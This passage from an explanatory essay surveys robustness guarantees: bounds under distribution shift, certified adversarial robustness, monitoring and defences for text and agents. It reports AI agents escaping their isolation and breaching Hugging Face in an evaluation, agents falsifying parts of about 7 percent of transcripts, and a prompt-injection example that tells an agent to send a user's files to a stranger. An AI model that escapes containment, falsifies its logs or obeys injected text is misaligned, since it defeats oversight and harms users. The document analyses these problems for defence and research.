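Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, address a different part of the objection. Many bounds contain a term for how much the labelling rule differs between the two domains at the same input. If the domains share no inputs, this term is undefined, because the source has no labelling rule at a target input. Chen and Xia instead match source inputs to target inputs and compare the labels at the matched inputs. They find the matching by optimal transport, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance, with a small extra term that makes the best matching unique.

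Their bound follows from considering one matched pair. Moving from the source example to the target example changes the loss for two reasons. The true labels differ, and the model's predictions differ because the inputs do. If the loss is the absolute error and the model's output changes by at most L_h per unit of distance, averaging over all pairs gives

R_T ≤ R_S + L_h × (average distance between matched inputs) + (average difference between their labels).

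The bound is 0.35 when the source error is 0.05, L_h is 0.5, the average distance is 0.4 and the average label difference is 0.1. The bound contains no joint error λ and does not require overlap.

The distance between input distributions is hard to estimate when there are many features. Two samples from the same distribution can be far apart because points in a high-dimensional space rarely lie close together. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half and subtracting the squared distances within the domains from the squared distances between them. If the distance between domains is 10.5 and the distance within each is 10, the corrected estimate is √(10.5² − 10²), or about 3.2. The correction makes the estimate more accurate but removes a safety margin, since an upper bound remains valid when the distance is overestimated. Their theorem on the corrected estimate applies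 only above a sample size that it does not specify.

One test of the bound used a public competition to predict how mutations change the temperature stability of enzymes. A small network with 20 input features, trained on the largest enzyme family, predicted the results for 179 other families. The measured errors were generally just below the estimated bounds, making these bounds much tighter than most in this field. The bound also separates the effect of unfamiliar inputs from that of changed labels, so a researcher can see why a model failed on a given family.

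Estimating the label difference requires labelled examples from the target, which is a drawback for certification. Anyone who has these examples can measure the model's target error directly, without knowing L_h. The distance in the bound can be measured when labelled target data exist, but the sceptics are concerned with deployments where they do not.

### Limiting deployment to what has been sampled

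A developer can also restrict the deployment until it matches the sample. A hospital might let a diagnostic model read images only from scanners the hospital has audited, and send all other images to a radiologist. The hospital can check the scanner's serial number, so it doesn't have to measure any distance between images.

Mistakes in the check add little to the bound. Suppose 5 percent of images come from unaudited scanners, and the check accepts a tenth of these and all of the others. About 0.5 percent of the accepted images then come from outside the audited domain. If the audit limits the error within the domain to 3 percent, the error on all accepted images is at most about 3.5 percent, even if the model is wrong on every image from outside the domain.

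This answers the sceptics for narrow tasks whose inputs change slowly. A general-purpose assistant is useful because people can ask it anything, so a similar restriction would remove much of its value. Limiting an agent's tools and network connections can restrict the situations it reaches, but only if the limits hold. OpenAI had isolated the agents in its July evaluation and tested the isolation, but the agents got around it through previously unknown flaws.

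### Monitoring after release

Monitoring provides the missing sample after deployment, when every interaction comes from the true target distribution, including users' reactions and the consequences of the agent's own actions. The developer can label a random sample of this traffic and update the estimate as the traffic changes.

The drawback is that the failures are real. A service with ten million uses a day reaches three million in about seven hours. If it fails once in a million uses, about three failures will have happened by then. That may be acceptable for a mislabelled photograph, which someone can correct, but not when the first failure does irreversible damage.

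A monitor that stops a harmful sequence early can reduce this harm. OpenAI reports that its monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, were not running on the July evaluation. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, its staff now have to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI made its estimate with knowledge of the incident, and METR's investigation did not extend to checking OpenAI's claims.

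A monitor also needs accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Estimating an agent's failure rate from its logs therefore requires a separate record that the agent cannot change. METR's staff also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

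## Whether the set of possible perturbations can be written down

A bound on adversarial risk requires someone to write down the perturbation set B(x) in advance, though it does not require a sample of the attacker's inputs. The bound covers all attacks in this set, but no others. Sceptics doubt that anyone can write down a set that includes the perturbations real attackers use but excludes changes that alter the correct answer.

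### Why norm balls became the standard

Most research on images uses a norm ball, which contains every image within a fixed distance ε of the original. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any one colour value. Under the ℓ2 norm it is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and under the ℓ1 norm it is the sum of the absolute values of all the changes. Early work found that changes too small for people to see could fool accurate classifiers, and a small enough ball contains only changes that people can't see. Norm balls are also convenient because an attack algorithm can easily move an image back into the ball, and research groups that use the same ε can compare their results.

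*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls this threat model "highly limited" but useful, because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues similarly describe robustness within a norm ball as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. Such a test can therefore give good reason to reject a model, but not to consider it safe.

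### What norm balls leave out

Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white vertical stripes sideways by one pixel changes every colour value by the maximum possible amount, although a person would hardly notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a one-pixel shift is a large change in any ℓp norm for most images. Rotation, fog and snow can also move an image far outside a small ℓp ball while leaving its content intact. A 5 by 5 pixel sticker on a CIFAR-10 image can change 75 colour values from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 length of that change is 8.7, about five times the 1.74 that an adversary reaches by changing every value by 8/255.

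A robustness guarantee for one norm implies little about robustness under another. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains every perturbation of Euclidean length up to 8/255, or about 0.03, but only some longer ones. *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) compared successful attacks under different norms on four image datasets. None of the ℓ1 attacks fell inside the ℓ∞ ball, and none of the ℓ∞ attacks fell inside the ℓ1 ball.

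Real attackers also have no reason to stay close to an original image. Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by which inputs they can submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can detect | no compelling example found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed off a screen |
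| Any input that looks genuine | a disguise that fools face recognition without alerting the guards |
| Any input that carries certain content | a spam image made from scratch, or malware that still works |
| Any input at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The small norm ball is closest to the top row, which is the only row without an example. A common motivation is that someone could alter a stop sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over would be easier, and that self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway.

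### When the correct label changes inside the set

Enlarging the set of perturbations may add inputs whose correct label differs from the original's. Adversarial risk counts any prediction other than the original label as an error, so Ashtiani and colleagues note that even the true labelling then has positive adversarial risk. One could instead compare the model's prediction on each altered input with that input's own correct label, but the training data do not contain those labels.

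Suppose a share p of inputs have an allowed alteration that changes the correct label. For each such input, a model either changes its answer somewhere in the set, which counts towards adversarial risk, or gives the same answer throughout and is wrong on the altered input. So

adversarial risk + true worst-case error ≥ p,

where the true worst-case error compares every altered input with its own correct label. If p is large, a low adversarial risk implies that the model is often wrong.

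Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They took a published model proven to keep the correct label on at least 87 percent of test images when each pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers then edited 50 random test images by hand within that limit, trying to turn each digit into a different one. Forty people labelled the edited images alongside unmodified digits. For 88 percent of the edited images, at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a new label.

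With p at about 88 percent and a certified adversarial risk of at most 13 percent, the true worst-case error must be at least about 75 percent. In the experiment, the model disagreed with the human labels on 88 percent of the hand-edited images. On 100 images altered by an automatic method, the model gave the original label for 96 percent but agreed with people on only 63 percent. The proof was correct, but it covered too large a set of perturbations.

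Robust training made this problem worse. When people gave a new label to images that had been automatically altered by up to 0.3 per pixel, an undefended network gave the same new label 33 percent of the time, while a network trained against PGD with the same limit never did. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

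Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no simple choice of distance can remove the dilemma. A distance is aligned if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each digit, a classifier could label any image correctly by finding the nearest example. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. Without one, a developer can still choose a perturbation set small enough that labels never change inside it. The bound is then meaningful but covers fewer attacks.

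Mangal and colleagues state that if inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart, and the correct label is constant within ε of every input, then the share of inputs on which a model is certifiably right is a meaningful lower bound on its accuracy under any attack within ε. They cite evidence that the images in standard datasets are far enough apart. This supports the first condition, but the correct label could still change between two dataset images. The hand-edited digits lie in such gaps, because MNIST contains only centred, cleaned-up digits.

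### Attacks that the training did not include

A model trained against one perturbation set may still resist others. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 48 models and eight attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Six of the attacks were used to measure robustness to unforeseen attacks: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG form of an image, and fog, snow and textured noise placed to harm the model's accuracy most.

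Each score is the sum of a model's accuracies at six attack strengths, divided by the sum of the best accuracies achieved by training against that same attack. A score of 100 therefore means that the model does as well as models trained against the attack, not that it is always right. The table shows some of the results, with ℓ∞ limits on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Score against ℓ∞ attacks | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
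|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ changes up to 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Against ℓ∞ changes up to 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Against ℓ∞ changes up to 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Against ℓ2 changes up to 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Every adversarially trained model did better on unforeseen attacks than the ordinary one, so robustness transferred to some extent. But a developer who looked only at ℓ∞ attacks would choose the limit of 16, although a limit of 4 gives more protection against the other attacks and higher ordinary accuracy. Kang and colleagues also found that training against more attacks did not easily improve the results. The models date from 2019, so the mismatch between the two measures is more informative about current networks than the individual scores are.

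### Turning failed attacks into proofs

Formal verification gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which attack algorithms cannot. The simplest method passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, and the inputs a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 may each change by up to 0.1. The output is 0.4 for the original inputs and stays between −0.1 and 0.9 for every allowed change. Repeating this for each layer gives a range for every class score. If the correct class's range lies entirely above the range of every other class, no allowed change to the input can change the answer.

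The ranges are often wider than they need to be. If two units both output a, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic allows it to be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, so the method may fail to verify a safe image. Exact methods avoid these errors but require much more computation. According to Mangal and colleagues, leading tools for verifying an already-trained network could take up to five minutes per image on a small residual network and still leave at least a fifth of the images undecided. At five minutes each, 10,000 images would take about 35 days.

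The bound is valid if every image that the verifier cannot confirm is counted as an error. If the verifier confirms that a network is right on 60 percent of 10,000 held-out images, the network's adversarial risk is at most 40 percent plus the 1.2 points that Hoeffding's inequality adds at 95 percent confidence.

### Networks designed for verification

Verification is easier if the network is built for it. Suppose the sign of a network's output f(x) decides between two classes, and f changes by at most K per unit of distance the input moves. K is called a Lipschitz constant, and the decision cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/K. With f(x) = 0.6 and K = 2, the certified radius is 0.3. The product of the layers' spectral norms can serve as K, but it can be much larger than the smallest valid value. For the earlier five-layer network with K = 32, the same output would give a radius of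 0.019.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this looseness because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so the product of their spectral norms is exactly 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, train networks whose weight matrices stay orthogonal throughout training. They also prove that a convolution of a single image channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so they replaced convolutions with shifts. Their networks have one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet up to 8 percent higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

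Randomized smoothing's guarantee holds only with high probability. The method's many noisy evaluations take so much computation that researchers typically test it on 1 percent of ImageNet's validation images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods for ℓ2 perturbations.

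More sampling increases the radius that smoothing can certify, but only slowly. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and all 1,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label. With 99.9 percent confidence, that label's probability is at least 99.3 percent, which certifies a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 1.91, an increase of little more than half for a hundred times as much computation.

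These radii are small. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and an alteration of length 1 spread evenly over them changes each by less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Turning a single black pixel white is an alteration of length 1.73, which is outside the certified ball. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph using an alteration of length 19. Certificates for natural images therefore seem to avoid covering alterations that change the correct label, but they omit nearly everything an attacker could do to a photograph.

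It also becomes harder to tell how robust a network is at larger radii. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) studied networks that assign a class to every pixel, using photographs of pets. The gap between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest of several attacks seemed to widen as the radius grew. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two, since the certificate may be too pessimistic and the attacks may have missed some errors.

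A model can also perform certification while in use, answering only if it can certify that its answer is constant within ε of the input it received. If an adversary moved the original input by at most ε, the original lies within that distance, so the answer is the one the model would have given without the attack. That answer may still be wrong, and the adversary may be able to make the model abstain.

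### Text and agents

The number of possible alterations to a text is enormous even when the attacker can add only a few words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker who inserts 20 tokens at one position in a prompt can choose from 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, insertions. Testing a billion of them every second for a year would cover about 3 × 10¹⁶.

The number of possible alterations does not by itself rule out a proof, since a small norm ball around an image also contains too many to test. Interval methods work for images because every alteration in the ball is numerically close to the original. Swapping one token for another can change the numerical representation a lot, so the intervals have to be much wider and usually prove little.

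Choosing which texts to include is harder still. The number of edits does not measure how much the meaning changes. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a prescription adds one character and multiplies the dose by ten, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. A user with a harmful request can also phrase it in any way from the start, like the spammer who draws a new image.

Agents make this harder because they read web pages, emails and the outputs of other programs, and outsiders can write some of this text. Suppose someone adds a sentence to a page that an agent reads. If the sentence says that a meeting has moved to three o'clock, the agent should update the calendar. If it tells the agent to send the user's files to a stranger, the agent should ignore it. Both insertions may have the same length, so length alone can't determine whether an insertion should be allowed to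 change the agent's behaviour. There is no agreed rule for which texts should lead to the same response.

A proof is possible for a narrower task. Suppose a filter recognises a harmful request in its plain form, and the attacker can only hide it by appending up to 20 tokens. Erase-and-check, a method by Aounon Kumar and colleagues, runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by deleting one to 20 tokens from the end. One of these is the plain request, so the filter catches it whichever of the 10⁹⁴ endings the attacker chose. The extra checks cause more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless texts, 21 checks could flag up to 21 percent of harmless prompts. If the 20 tokens can be scattered through a request of 100 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² ways to delete them, too many to check. The method also doesn't protect against a reworded request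 that the filter does not recognise.

### Learning the set from examples

Some perturbations have a simple formula. A rotation depends on one number, so a developer can bound the angle instead of the change in each pixel. Fog has no such formula, but a network can learn the change from pairs of photographs of the same scene in clear and foggy weather. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed such an approach in 2020. Their generator network takes an image and a short list of numbers, called a code, and produces an altered image. The perturbation set contains everything the generator can produce from codes within a chosen distance of zero.

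Held-out pairs can show how much natural variation the learned set covers. Suppose the set contains the foggy version for 970 of 1,000 new scenes. Then, with 95 percent confidence, the set misses the foggy version of at most 6.9 percent of such scenes. The error rate in this kind of fog is therefore at most the adversarial risk over the learned set plus 6.9 percentage points.

This argument works for weather because nobody chooses the fog to defeat the model, but an attacker can look for alterations that the generator cannot produce. One could instead train a second network to judge whether two images have the same meaning, and define the set as all pairs it accepts. Mangal and colleagues object that the adversary may be able to fool both networks at once, which would invalidate the certificate.

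### Learning from an attacker

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, asked whether a learner can do without a description of the set. Their learner has access to a perfect attack oracle, which takes any model and labelled example and either confirms that the model is correct on every allowed perturbation or returns one on which it is wrong. The simplest algorithm goes through the training examples, updates the model whenever the oracle returns a perturbation, and stops once the oracle finds no errors on any example.

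The number of updates depends on the Littlestone dimension of the model class, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time. For instance, suppose a spam filter blocks messages that score above a cut-off, chosen from about a million possible cut-offs. If one of them is always right, the filter can use the middle of the remaining candidates and discard about half of them after each mistake. It therefore makes at most about 20 mistakes, so the Littlestone dimension is about 20.

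The final model depends only on the alterations that caused updates, so a compression bound applies. Training requires on the order of (Littlestone dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, where ε is now the allowed adversarial risk. This holds for every perturbation set, provided some model in the class is perfectly robust.

A finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning when the perturbation set is known, but a learner that has only an oracle needs the Littlestone dimension to be finite. Threshold classifiers on the real line have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so they are robustly learnable when the set is known but not with only an oracle.

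Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that whoever programs a perfect oracle still has to build the perturbation set into it, and that a perfect search is generally intractable even for simple sets. They therefore also consider an imperfect attacker, such as PGD. The learner can then guarantee a low error rate against future attacks by that algorithm, as long as it does not change. But real attackers change their methods, and adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences.

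Another of their results covers attackers who adapt. After each successful attack, someone supplies the correct label and the learner updates its model. If some model in the class is perfectly robust, the total number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, for any perturbation set and any attacker. For the spam filter, that is about 20. They also prove that for some perturbation set, an attacker can force about 10 successful attacks, even if the learner knows the exact distribution of unaltered messages.

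The limit on successful attacks is far less useful for a neural network. ResNet-18 takes 374 million bits to store, so the general limit for a finite class is 374 million. If a spammer finds wording that no model in the class can handle, there may be no limit. Even a few successful attacks are acceptable only when each does little harm and someone notices it.

### Restricting what can be submitted

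A developer can also make the perturbation set small by limiting the inputs. A form with ten yes-or-no questions and three menus of 20 options each allows 2¹⁰ × 20³ = 8,192,000 different inputs, few enough to run the model on all of them. The set is then every possible completed form, so no measure of similarity is needed. Someone still has to specify the correct output for each input, but for many forms a few written rules can do this.

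The restriction does not stop applicants from lying, so a model may make the right decision for the answers on the form but the wrong one for the applicant. The restriction also works only where a form can hold all the relevant information, which excludes most uses of a chatbot. An agent could receive a meeting time as a number instead of free text, but the contents of an arbitrary web page cannot be restricted in this way.

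When an attacker's changes cannot be completely restricted, a model can rely on features that are hard to fake. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that an imperfect malware detector may still be useful if it does this. This deters attackers who don't find the effort worthwhile, but it does not bound the error against a determined attacker.

### Sensors with a known maximum error

In some physical systems, the perturbation set can be written down from engineering specifications. Suppose a network uses six pressure sensors to decide whether to open a valve, and each sensor is accurate to within 0.1 bar. The true pressures lie in a box around the readings, at a Euclidean distance of at most 0.1 × √6, or about 0.245 bar. If the network's output is 0.6 from the decision threshold and changes by at most 2 per bar, the decision is the same everywhere within 0.3 bar of the readings. The sensor errors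 therefore cannot have changed it.

If the correct decision changes somewhere inside the box, the readings are too imprecise to determine it, and the system can fall back on a safe action such as closing the valve. The dilemma about labels remains, but as an ordinary engineering problem. The guarantee holds only while the sensors meet their specification. A blocked pipe or an attacker who tampers with the wiring can push a reading beyond the stated error.

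The set of possible perturbations is harder to write down for systems that use cameras. Mangal and colleagues cite safety proofs in which a more accurate vision model led to a stronger guarantee for the whole system. They also cite evidence that robustly trained models tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are robust, and suggest that robustness may therefore improve overall safety. But a manufacturer can limit only the noise that a camera adds to each pixel. If someone puts a sticker on a road sign, or fog covers the road, the vision model can misread the scene even if the camera records it perfectly.
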